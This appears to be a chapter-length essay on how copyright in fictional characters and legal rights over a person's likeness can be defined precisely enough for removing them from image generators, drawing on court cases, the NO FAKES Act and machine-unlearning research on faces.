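A fictional character should be easier to define than a style. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is in Hollie Mengert's style will usually agree at once on whether it shows Darth Vader. A character has a name, an owner and official pictures, and American courts let the owner claim copyright in the character itself, separately from any one film or comic. But the courts' definition of a character includes much that no single picture shows.

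### When a character has its own copyright

Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car, and sold them for about $90,000 each. He copied the cars from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, which looked different from each other and from the cars in the comics. DC Comics, Batman's publisher, sued him, and he argued that copyright did not cover the car as it appeared on screen. In *DC Comics v. Towle*, Judge Ikuta (2015) wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion against him and drew a three-part test from earlier cases.

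Under the test, a character must generally have physical as well as conceptual qualities, so a figure from a comic or a film qualifies more easily than one from a novel. It must also be "sufficiently delineated" for people to recognise it as the same character whenever it appears, and especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The Batmobile passed because it had appeared in drawings and as a real car, was nearly always bat-like and full of the latest weapons, and did things that ordinary cars don't, such as turning with reverse rockets.

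The distinctiveness requirement excludes stock characters. Ikuta's example is a masked magician in standard magician's clothes who only performs tricks and reveals how they work. Copyright would therefore not support a request to remove "the wizard" from a model, though it might support a request to remove a particular wizard.

A character must have consistent traits to qualify for protection, but its appearance can change. James Bond qualifies whichever actor plays him, because he is always cold-blooded, sophisticated, a good shot and fond of martinis. An earlier Ninth Circuit case concerned Eleanor, a car that is a yellow Mustang in one version of the film *Gone in 60 Seconds* and a silver Shelby in the other. The court gave no weight to that difference. The judges were more interested in the plot, in which things go wrong whenever the hero tries to steal Eleanor.

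An image filter can't use most of this, because traits such as a licence to kill aren't visible in a picture. A filter that learned the faces of past Bonds would miss the next actor, and one that looked for dinner jackets, pistols and martinis would block many pictures of other men. In this respect Bond is much like Mondrian's style, a combination of common elements. Darth Vader is far easier to filter because his mask hardly changes. Characters therefore differ a great deal in how precisely they can be specified for a filter, and the easiest to specify are those that people can recognise from their outlines.

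Courts also use the three-part test only to decide whether copyright covers a character. They determine separately whether a particular picture infringes, by looking for substantial similarity.

### Why no formula measures similarity

Before comparing two works, a court is supposed to filter out what copyright doesn't protect, such as facts, ideas and stock elements. If little remains, the work has "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copies. A work with a lot of protected material has "thick" protection, which also covers looser imitations. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, give ordinary product photographs as an example of thin protection and well-developed fictional characters as an example of thick protection.

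Copyright protects some works more broadly than others, so no single measure of similarity can separate lawful pictures from infringing ones. Suppose a program scores how alike two pictures are, from 0 to 1. A photographer takes her own picture of a vodka bottle that somebody else has already photographed, and the two pictures score an invented 0.95. A model paints Super Mario in watercolour, in a pose Nintendo has never drawn, and the result scores an invented 0.60 against the closest official picture. The law would probably allow the photograph and might well forbid the painting, but any threshold low enough to block the painting would also block the photograph. A developer could set a different threshold for each kind of work, but somebody would first have to decide how broadly each work is protected. Haviv and colleagues point out that this can change, because a character can gain protection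 as its owner develops it, and an element can lose protection once it becomes an industry standard.

People disagree about whether two works are similar even when they see them side by side. In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis with his finger to his lips. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced the photograph to make a stencil and tattooed the image on a friend's arm with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference". In 2024 a jury decided that the tattoo and the photograph were not substantially similar.

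In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let that verdict stand. The court's test has two halves, a comparison of specific features and an ordinary person's overall impression, and Sedlik had to win on both. For the second half, the trial judge had told the jurors to compare the works' "total concept and feel" without expert help. Two of the three appeal judges, Johnstone and Wardlaw, made clear that they would have found infringement if free to compare only the protected elements. Johnstone called the second half of the test standardless and noted that the court had never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under it. Wardlaw pointed out that the US statute excludes concepts from copyright, which makes "total concept" an odd thing for a jury to compare.

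In June 2026 Chief Judge Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, vacated that ruling, so it no longer has any force, and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer asked those judges in late September to stop using the overall-impression test. The judges have not announced a decision.

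Wardlaw would keep only the comparison of protected elements, which would at least let judges explain their results and correct a jury's. According to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied the filtering step strictly in a dispute over *Top Gun*, decided on the same day as the tattoo case, and the dispute ended without a trial. But filtering only works once somebody has said which elements are protected, and Learned Hand thought nobody could fix that boundary. The tattoo case also raises a practical problem for engineers, because a detector trained on conflicting judgments will learn the disagreement too. Von Drachenberg admitted that the main features were very similar, and jurors and judges still came to opposite conclusions.

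### Mickey Mouse as a target

Suppose Disney asks a developer to stop its image generator from producing Mickey Mouse, but gives only the character's name. Deleting Disney's own pictures from the training data would not be enough, as the holiday photographs in CommonCanvas showed, so the developer has to define the target by what may not appear in the output.

The developer needs to know which version of Mickey Mouse to target. US copyright in his early cartoons lasts 95 years from publication, so more versions of him have entered the public domain since the bare-handed, black-and-white mouse of *Steamboat Willie* did. Mickey first wore white gloves in a 1929 cartoon, which entered the public domain in January 2025. The sorcerer's apprentice of *Fantasia* (1940) stays under copyright until the end of 2035. If an engineer had written a filter rule in 2024 that allowed bare-handed Mickeys and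 blocked gloved ones, gloves would have stopped being a valid reason to block an image within a year. Because the definition changes over time, someone would have to revise the target every January.

Some pictures can't be classified by date, though. Copyright in a later version covers only what that version added, and a model may mix features from several versions, such as by giving the 1928 body red shorts and the eyes of a cartoon from 1940. Informed people can disagree about whether an added colour or pupil is original enough for copyright, so the boundary between the public-domain mouse and the protected one, which shifts over time, is also vague.

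"Mickey Mouse" can mean only the cartoon figure, or it can also cover a Disney World employee in a full Mickey suit, or even a child in a headband with round ears. Disney can say which it means in one sentence. A developer who doesn't ask might block many family photographs taken at the park, or might let users get the character by asking for "a man in a Mickey costume".

Parody is harder to specify because its legality depends on context. In the 1970s a group of cartoonists published comic books in which Disney characters had sex and took drugs. Disney won the resulting case, *Walt Disney Productions v. Air Pirates* (1978), but US law does permit some parodies as fair use. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the parodist took and the effect on the original's market. A filter can't judge these factors from the image alone, and if it made an exception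 whenever a user typed "parody", many users would soon type it to get around the filter. Trademark protection can outlast copyright and also depends on context. Anyone may use the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse in a new cartoon, but printing him on a T-shirt that looks like official merchandise may still mislead buyers.

The line between Mickey Mouse and other cartoon mice is vague. Five of Mickey's features are his round black ears, white face with a dark peak above the forehead, shorts with two buttons, gloves, and oversized shoes. A model can draw a mouse with any combination of these, which gives 32 mice. Most people would call the one with all five Mickey and the one with none just a mouse, but the other 30 lie in between. Counting features won't settle which of those are Mickey, since the ears surely matter more than the shoes. In the 1977 case about McDonald's advertising characters,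 the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding of infringement even though the characters differed in clothing, colours, features and mannerisms.

A reasonable target, written in December 2026, might be "any picture that most viewers would recognise as Disney's Mickey Mouse in a version first published after 1930, including a person in a full costume but not a person wearing only mouse ears". This makes clear which costumes count, but the year will have to change in January 2027, when the cartoons of 1931 enter the public domain. The definition doesn't address parody, and "most viewers would recognise" still leaves some of the 30 mice in doubt, though an auditor could at least have a panel of viewers vote on them.

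The date is the weakest part of that wording. Viewers recognise Mickey easily, but few could say in which year he was first drawn with pupils. If the developer deletes "in a version first published after 1930", people will apply the definition far more consistently, though it will also block a version of Mickey that everyone may lawfully draw. A company can choose to block that version in its own product, but copyright gives Disney no right to demand it. People can identify a recognisable character fairly consistently, but they are much less consistent in identifying the part of it that the law still protects.

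### The studios' case against Midjourney

The most prominent lawsuit about characters and image generators mostly does not involve these borderline cases. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, in federal court in California in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued later that year, and the court has joined the two cases. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) lists Superman, Scooby-Doo, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson, Yoda and Darth Vader among the characters in dispute. In their original complaint, Disney and Universal identified characters by name and printed Midjourney's pictures of them next to official ones.

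That is definition by example. It works well enough for existing pictures, because a court can compare each one with its original. But it doesn't establish which other pictures would count as Yoda. If the studios win and ask for changes to the model, someone will have to decide whether a small green hermit with slightly shorter ears still counts as Yoda.

Midjourney's overall defence is fair use, so the case could end without any ruling on how close to Yoda a picture has to be to infringe. The company also argues that if the studios train their own AI models on other people's work, that is evidence the industry considers the practice fair. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests. Midjourney asked for a review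 of that decision.

Midjourney has also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios answered in August that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the request when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) described the latest order, and no ruling on infringement or fair use has followed.

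The order of September 29, 2026, may help with the question of definition. Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and video, with captions, used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The studios could then count how many pictures of Darth Vader came from films and how many from fans at conventions. Outsiders have rarely had the data to measure how widely a character appears in a commercial model's training set.

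### Limiting the chance of a copy

Because similarity is hard to reduce to a formula, some computer scientists have tried to avoid measuring it. Copyright forbids copying but allows independent creation, so two poets who have never read each other can write the same line without infringing. A model that behaves almost as if it had never seen a work should therefore be almost incapable of copying it, however a court defines a copy.

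Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak turned this idea into a definition in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They call it near access-freeness. For each protected work, take a clean model, one trained without access to that work. The real model meets the definition if, for every prompt x and every possible output y,

Pr[real model outputs y, given x] ≤ 2^k × Pr[clean model outputs y, given x]

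The number k sets how far the real model may depart from the clean one: an output may be at most 2 to the power of k times as likely as it would be from the clean model. With k = 0, no output may be more likely than it would be from the clean model. With k = 5, an output may be up to 32 times as likely. If the clean model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain drawing by accident, the real model's chance is at most 32 in a million. With k = 20, the factor is slightly over a million, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer restricts that drawing.

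The inequality has the same form as the definition of removal by retraining, but it compares outputs instead of trained models. It also applies in only one direction, so it allows the real model to be much less likely than the clean one to produce a given output.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data into two halves and trains a model on each. For any prompt, the combined model gives each possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to one. If a drawing occurs in only one half of the data, the other half's model was trained without it. Suppose the first model would reproduce the drawing 10% of the time and the second one time in a million. The combined model starts with the lower figure, one in a million. If the lower figures for all possible outputs add up to 1/32, scaling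 multiplies each by 32, which again gives 32 in a million. So k depends on how similar the two models' probabilities are. Where they are similar, k is small and the combined model's outputs differ little from those of either model.

The inequality holds for every output, so nobody has to define similarity to check it. This is useful, but the developer still has to define the work when splitting the data, because the construction requires the work to appear in only one half. This is easy for a single obscure drawing. Mickey Mouse, however, will appear in both halves, so both models will give him a high probability, and the lower of the two will still be high. To prevent this, the developer has to put every picture of Mickey in one half, including costumes and fan art, which requires deciding what counts as a picture of Mickey.

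The clean model has the same problem. If it draws Mickey one time in ten, as a model like CommonCanvas might, a limit of 32 times that rate exceeds 100%, so the real model could draw him every time.

### Objections and a second definition

*Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* (2024), by Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran, criticizes near access-freeness on legal grounds. Near access-freeness resembles the guarantees that researchers developed for private data, which aim to stop anyone from learning what a particular record contains. Copyright is meant to let the public learn from works while reserving only the expression to the author, but near access-freeness limits all of a work's influence alike. It can therefore restrict too much. If one biography is the only source for the date of a composer's wedding, a model trained without it won't know the date, and a model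 held close to that one will hardly ever mention it, even though copyright doesn't protect the date. It can also restrict too little, since a novel may survive in reviews, quotations and fan fiction after the developer has removed the book.

Both criticisms seem right, but the second is more serious. Suppressing some facts that anyone may use is only wasteful, whereas a guarantee that lets a protected character through because other people have drawn him too fails at its original purpose of protecting the owner.

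Aloni Cohen proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user copy a work word for word. A bound on single answers can fail to protect a whole work when a user sends repeated prompts. Suppose a user asks for a 20-line poem, one line per prompt, and the clean model would produce each line correctly one time in 32. Its chance of producing the entire poem is then (1/32)^20, or about one in 10^30. With k = 5, the real model may produce every line with certainty while each answer stays within the bound.

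Even without such a method, a user can improve the odds by repeating the request. Over ten thousand separate requests for the drawing with the one-in-a-million chance, a clean model would have about a 1% chance of producing it at least once. A real model at the limit of 32 in a million would have about a 27% chance.

Cohen bases his replacement on a practice from software companies, where engineers who want to write a compatible program without copying sometimes work in a "clean room", meaning that they have never seen the original code. He imagines a user working with a model that never had access to the work or to anything derived from it. If the user would be very unlikely to end up with a copy there, the user is blameless. A model has clean-room protection if every blameless user is also unlikely to end up with a copy when using the real model. The definition covers everything the user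 does, including the 20 prompts for the poem. The guarantee excludes users who supply the work themselves, such as someone who pastes in a chapter of a novel and asks the model to repeat it, because they would get a copy in the clean room too.

Cohen proved that differential privacy gives clean-room protection if the training dataset is what he calls golden, which roughly means that no more than one item in it derives from any one protected work. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can change the trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. A careful developer might get close to a golden dataset for novels. This isn't possible for a famous cartoon character unless thousands of drawings, photographs and toys can count as a single item, and differential privacy gets much weaker as the protected item grows.

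Both definitions leave questions for a court. Under near access-freeness, someone must decide which training items contain the work and how large a k is acceptable. If an owner sues over a picture, the court must still decide whether it is a copy. Cohen's definition takes the legal test of substantial similarity as given, and a court would also have to decide which items derive from the work and whether the user was blameless. That is perhaps the more honest division of labour, because engineers prove a claim about probabilities and leave the legal questions to the court.

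### Memorisation and copying

Researchers more often look for copies directly, by trying to make a model reproduce its training data. When they succeed, they say the model has memorised the data, and courts have begun to treat their results as evidence. Adi Haviv and the four critics of near access-freeness have since argued that memorisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement.

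Memorisation isn't enough to identify a protected work, because models also memorise a lot that copyright doesn't protect. Haviv and colleagues mention phone numbers, book titles and a standard mannequin that sellers use to display T-shirts. Researchers also tend to give the model hints. In one experiment, they extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting the model with other passages from the book. That proves the model holds some information about the book, but Haviv and colleagues deny that information alone makes a copy. They compare the model to an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. The file holds as much information as the readable version, but it arguably isn't a copy of the work.

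Infringement doesn't require memorisation either, because a model can infringe without reproducing any training picture. Image generators draw recognisable characters in new poses and styles, sometimes from prompts that don't name them. Haviv and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of Super Mario that a Google model generated. To their knowledge, none of the pictures was in its training data, though outsiders can hardly check that. Whether the example shows infringement without memorisation also depends on what memorisation means. A model that can draw Mario from any angle has clearly retained something about him from many pictures. Tests that search for copies of single files won't detect this kind of learned concept.

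A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of a work from a model, the model is a copy in the legal sense. A German court adopted a similar view in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI. By contrast, Bracha (2024) argues in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* that a copy made only for training, whose expression nobody will ever enjoy, doesn't use anything that copyright covers. He accepts that an output substantially similar to a work may infringe.

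The changes a removal request can demand depend on whether the model itself can be an infringing copy. If it can, a filter leaves the copy in place, and the owner has a reason to demand changes to the parameters. If only outputs matter, copyright requires only suppression, and testing for memorised files is the wrong test. Haviv and colleagues propose that auditors check whether an output resembles protected expression, whether the likeness is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether it would have arisen without access to the work. An engineer can run the check on varied prompts today. The check on access needs a model trained without the work, and the check on protected expression needs the judgement on which the jurors and judges in Sedlik's case disagreed.

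## Defining a person's likeness

No court has to decide who the singer Bette Midler is, and unlike a fictional character, she doesn't have versions that enter the public domain at different times. That should make her an easier target than a character or a style, but a model contains only patterns from which it can produce faces and voices that people take for hers. A request to remove her therefore covers whatever people would recognise as Bette Midler, which can include songs she never recorded.

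A person's likeness is the set of features that let others recognise them, such as a face or a voice. American courts have debated for decades which features it includes, mostly in disputes over advertisements.

### Sound-alikes, a look-alike and a robot

In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, and her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Ford had permission to use the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that under California law a company may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

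The same court applied this rule to Tom Waits in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Waits, who has a gravelly voice and refuses to do commercials, sued over a radio advertisement for corn chips sung by an imitator. Frito-Lay argued that the jury might have confused his voice with his musical style, which anyone may copy. The judges replied that the instructions had limited the jurors to his voice, and they upheld more than $2 million in damages. The jurors had to consider whether people who knew Waits's voice would have believed that he was singing. This definition is fairly usable because it specifies whose recognition counts, and a developer could turn it into a listening test.

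Faces caused a harder problem in *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984). Dior's magazine advertisement of a wedding party included Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked strikingly like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Reynolds argued that she was entitled to use her own face, but the New York judge stopped the advertisement. He said that Reynolds could still use the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays. Whether her face counted as Onassis's picture therefore depended on how it was used.

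The furthest extension came in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had published a joke advertisement, set in the future, that showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board. Readers could recognise the robot as Vanna White, who turned the letters on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The Ninth Circuit agreed with Samsung that the robot was not White's "likeness" under California's statute. But it held that California's judge-made right of publicity protects a celebrity's identity more broadly, however an advertiser evokes it, and allowed White to take that claim to trial. The majority conceded that each detail meant little separately and relied on their combination, which is also how people recognise a Mondrian.

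Judge Alarcón dissented because he thought people would recognise White mainly from the game board. He argued that the majority had confused White with the part she played, since other performers also have blonde hair and wear gowns. When the full court refused to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Kozinski wrote a better-known dissent. He complained that advertisers could now be liable merely for reminding the public of a celebrity, and that the right the majority had recognised lacked any equivalent to copyright's limits, such as fair use and the distinction between ideas and expression.

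Kozinski's objection matters even more for a removal request than for a single advertisement. An engineer who had to remove White under the majority's standard couldn't rely on her face. A filter would need to catch the combination of wig, gown and letter board, which would also block most pictures of the show, including those of its later hosts. All four cases also concerned advertising, a context that an image filter can't detect.

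### A narrower definition in Congress

A bill now before the U.S. Congress defines likeness more tightly. The Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica must be new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must also show something the person never did, or materially change the character of a real performance.

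The bill doesn't define "highly realistic". In ordinary use the phrase suggests something that could pass for a real photograph or recording, which would exclude a newspaper cartoon and probably an oil painting. A carefully modelled video-game character is a borderline case.

"Readily identifiable" has no definition either, and unlike the question put to the Waits jury, it doesn't specify an audience. This makes little difference for a film star. But Senator Chris Coons, the bill's main sponsor, says it should protect people equally, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The eighth grader in a fake video would be readily identifiable to everyone at her school and to almost nobody else. If her classmates' recognition counts, as it surely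 should, an auditor can't test for her likeness by showing pictures to a panel of strangers.

None of the four older disputes involved a digital replica as the bill defines it. Hedwig and the Waits imitator were human singers, Reynolds was a real woman in front of a camera, and nobody would mistake Samsung's robot for a person. If an advertiser produced the same voices or the same face with AI today, the bill would probably apply, but it wouldn't cover an AI picture of a robot in a wig. The bill therefore covers fewer kinds of imitation than *White*, but it extends to people who aren't famous and to noncommercial uses.

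Several exclusions depend on context, including those for replicas in genuine news reports, in satire, parody, criticism and scholarship, and in uses that are "fleeting or negligible". A documentary or biographical film may show a replica of its subject, even with some fictionalisation, unless it creates a false impression that the person took part. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit depictions.

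The bill also exempts someone who publishes a replica from liability if the resemblance to a real person is purely coincidental and that person either has no public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value. This is sensible, because a model that generates millions of faces will sometimes produce one that resembles a real person. But a publisher can still be liable for a coincidental resemblance to a famous person whose likeness has commercial value.

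The bill seems written to allow for disagreement about what counts as a replica. If an online service has registered a contact for complaints and reasonably believes that some material isn't a replica, it owes only actual damages, not the fixed sums the bill otherwise sets, if a court later decides that the material is one.

The bill's provision on tools is probably the most important one for removal from models. A company is liable for offering a product only if the product is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose with the company's knowledge. A general image generator that can draw Taylor Swift doesn't meet that description, so the bill would not by itself require its developer to remove her likeness. OpenAI and YouTube have endorsed the bill.

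### Free speech and the bill's progress

Congress did not pass either of the two earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the current version by voice vote on June 18, 2026, but according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Mike Lee warned that a law protecting creators could "inadvertently chill free speech". Alex Padilla thought the new version was much improved but wanted better-tailored duties for businesses such as streaming services and video-game developers. Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt also had reservations.

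NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill would push platforms to remove too much lawful material. The penalties make this likely, because a platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply can owe up to $750,000 for each work, and removing a borderline video will often seem safer than defending it. The sponsors had added a procedure for challenging removals, but it helps only people who are willing to provide a notarised signature and a statement under penalty of perjury.

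On September 30 Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up a companion bill by late June (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

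### Tennessee, New York and Denmark

In the meantime, eight states have statutes specifically about AI-generated replicas, according to the law blog Byte Back. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which influenced the federal bill, covers any sound that is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual, whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. It doesn't require a computer or a high degree of realism, so Hedwig's singing could count. The Act also lets people sue the makers of tools whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness without consent. Donaldson expects the Act to survive if the federal bill passes, because the bill wouldn't override state digital-replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025.

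In December 2025, New York enacted a law requiring advertisers to disclose when they use a "synthetic performer", which means a computer-made figure that seems human but that nobody would recognise as a particular real performer. An advertiser with an invented face must therefore decide whether people would recognise it as a real performer, in which case the advertiser may need that performer's consent instead of a label. If the face reminds half the audience of a particular actress, the advertiser can't be sure which rule applies.

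Denmark's government proposed a comparable right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. The draft would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. It exempts caricature, satire and parody, unless they amount to seriously harmful misinformation. The Danish and American drafts both use realism as the main limit, but would leave courts to decide when an imitation is realistic enough.

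### A face as 512 numbers

Engineers need a definition that a program can apply, and for faces they usually use measurement. A face-recognition program such as ArcFace turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it to give similar lists to photographs of one person and different lists to photographs of different people. To compare two faces, the program multiplies the lists together number by number and adds up the results:

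similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

The program first scales each list so that its similarity to itself is 1. If each face had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would score 0. A generated face counts as Alice's if its similarity to reference photographs of Alice reaches a chosen threshold. Speaker-recognition programs compare recordings in much the same way. A human impersonator can fool listeners and still get a low score, so a program and a jury could disagree about a singer like Hedwig.

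Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, compared 23,856 pairs of photographs of different people and set the threshold at 0.1465, so that just under 1% of those pairs (238) would wrongly pass as the same person. The 1% rate is a convention. With a rate of 0.1%, the threshold would have been higher and fewer pictures would have counted as the person.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a removal counts as successful. *T2VUnlearning* (2025) reports how closely faces from several video generators still resembled five political figures after the researchers had tried to erase them. For one model, Hunyuan, the similarity scores were 0.09 for Barack Obama, 0.13 for Angela Merkel, 0.17 for Donald Trump, 0.18 for Elizabeth and 0.30 for Joe Biden. At a threshold of 0.1465, only Obama and Merkel count as erased. At 0.2, everyone except Biden does, and at 0.35, all five do. This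 is only an illustration, because thresholds don't carry over exactly between recognition set-ups and these scores are averages over many faces.

### An experiment on erasing look-alikes

Tok used the 0.1465 threshold to test erasure on Arc2Face, an image generator that takes a list of numbers representing a face instead of a written description. A small added program changed the numbers of the person to be erased into another person's before they reached the generator. This other person was the anchor, the substitute towards which an erasure method steers the target.

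To focus on people who are easy to confuse, Tok chose 30 of the nearly 6,000 people in a collection of celebrity photographs, picking those whose three nearest neighbours were closest to them by ArcFace's measure. Tok then redirected each of the 30 to one of those three neighbours, and the generator made 24 pictures per person.

When the anchor was the nearest neighbour, an average of 52% of the pictures still matched the original person, and only 9 of the 30 people disappeared completely. When the anchor was the least similar of the three, all 30 disappeared. The generator's ability to produce other people stayed at about 89% in both versions. AdaFace, a separate recognition program, gave nearly the same results: 8 people disappeared completely with the nearest neighbour and all 30 with the least similar anchor.

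Using the nearest neighbour as the anchor also made the model worse at depicting that neighbour. When Tok asked for pictures of the person who had served as the anchor, only 54% matched, compared with 94% for the least similar anchors. *T2VUnlearning* gives a general reason to expect such damage: human faces resemble each other more than different kinds of object do.

Some of these nearest neighbours may have been the same person as the one being erased. Their average similarity to that person was 0.87, about what one would expect between two sets of photographs of the same person. The collection may list some celebrities under two identity numbers, in which case Tok was redirecting those people to themselves. That would make the failures less surprising, and it would also show how little an engineer can learn from similarity scores about whether two similar faces belong to one person.

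The perfect score depends on how Tok defined a match. A picture matched the erased person only if its similarity to that person passed the threshold of 0.1465 and no one else in a comparison group of seven people was closer. With the least similar anchors, the median picture still had a similarity of 0.23 to the erased person, so at least half of the pictures passed the threshold. They counted as forgotten because they were even closer to the anchor. Tok's rule is reasonable, since a picture that clearly shows Bob shouldn't count as Alice just because they look alike. But if passing the threshold were enough for a match, the same experiment would have failed for at least half of the pictures.

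In *PIU*, Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026) also erase people from Arc2Face by steering them to an anchor. They reason that if two faces have almost the same numbers, the model already draws them almost identically, so training it to replace one with the other changes very little. They therefore look for an anchor whose similarity to the person is about 0.2. That is further away than Tok's most successful anchors, which average 0.29, so the two studies disagree less than it seems from Tok's account, which presents *PIU* as favouring nearby anchors.

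*PIU* also treats a person as a region rather than a list of photographs. During training, it blends the numerical representations of several photographs of the person so that the model also forgets the faces that fall between them. This is closer to what the requester wants, but the region has no natural boundary and may include somebody else's face.

### Twins, doubles, caricatures and old age

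Suppose Anna asks a developer to remove her face, but her identical twin Beth is an actress who wants to keep appearing. The program compares pictures with Anna's reference photographs, and Beth's pictures match too. Raising the threshold for a match won't help, because any threshold high enough to allow pictures of Beth will probably also allow many of Anna. Tok's rule, which compares a picture with both sisters and chooses the closer one, would assign many pictures almost at random. The developer could block Anna's name instead, but a user who typed Beth's name would get the same face. A precise definition of Anna's face also defines Beth's, and only the sisters can decide what the developer should do.

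An unrelated double poses a milder version of the same problem. A threshold might separate Reynolds from Onassis, since a recognition program can detect differences that a person glancing through a magazine would miss. But people who saw Dior's ad still thought of Onassis, and their impression mattered to the judge. If Reynolds agreed today to a realistic AI version of herself, the U.S. Senate bill could cover it as a replica of Onassis, and the bill's provision on coincidence wouldn't help because Onassis was famous.

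A program can make the opposite error with caricature. If a cartoonist draws a president with a giant chin and tiny eyes, people can still recognise him, but a program trained on photographs may find no match or no face at all. The bill would usually not cover the drawing because it isn't highly realistic, and the exclusion for satire might protect even a realistic version. Researchers sometimes try to remove more than the bill covers. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes erasing Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt from image generators, with prompts that include cyberpunk digital art of their faces. The researchers wanted "a woman" or "a man" to appear instead, even in these stylised pictures. That target is closer to the definition in *White* than to the bill's.

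Faces also change with age. If the reference photographs show a singer at 30, a generated picture of her at 75 may fall below the threshold even though her fans recognise her. The developer can add references from other decades and accept a match with any of them, but each added set makes it more likely that a stranger will match by accident. If each of five sets wrongly matches 1% of strangers, and the errors are independent, the five together wrongly match 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

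### What a request to forget someone covers

So far the target has been a face or a voice in a model's output. Bogen and colleagues point out that a person who asks a company to delete their data may want it removed rather than suppressed. They add that lawyers still debate how Europe's right to erasure applies to trained models, and that requiring a company to delete an entire model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of that right, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

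Even the training data is hard to divide by person. Suppose Alice asks a developer to delete every photograph of her, and one shows her at a birthday party with her mother and two cousins. Deleting it also removes three people who didn't ask to be removed. Blurring Alice's face keeps the others, but relatives may still recognise her by her dress or her place at the table. European law counts information as personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person, so the developer has to decide again whether she is recognisable, now with her face blurred.

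Alice also appears in the background of strangers' holiday photographs, which have no captions naming her. To find them, the developer needs a numerical record of her face, which she may be reluctant to provide when she wants her data deleted. The search would also match many other people. If the dataset contains 10 million other faces and the program wrongly matches 1% of them, it will return 100,000 pictures of strangers. If Alice appears in 50 pictures, the developer would delete about 2,000 pictures of strangers for each one of her. A stricter matching threshold would reduce the number of false matches but miss more of the small, blurred faces that the search was meant to find.

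A request to remove a public figure from a model may cover more than appearance. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, argue that people should be able to ask a developer to remove knowledge by describing what they want removed, because regulators and the public can't see the training data. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether forgetting a public figure should include the person's past actions, works and wider influence. Their experiments avoid this difficulty by using nested categories, where a model can forget a breed of dog and still recognise a dog.

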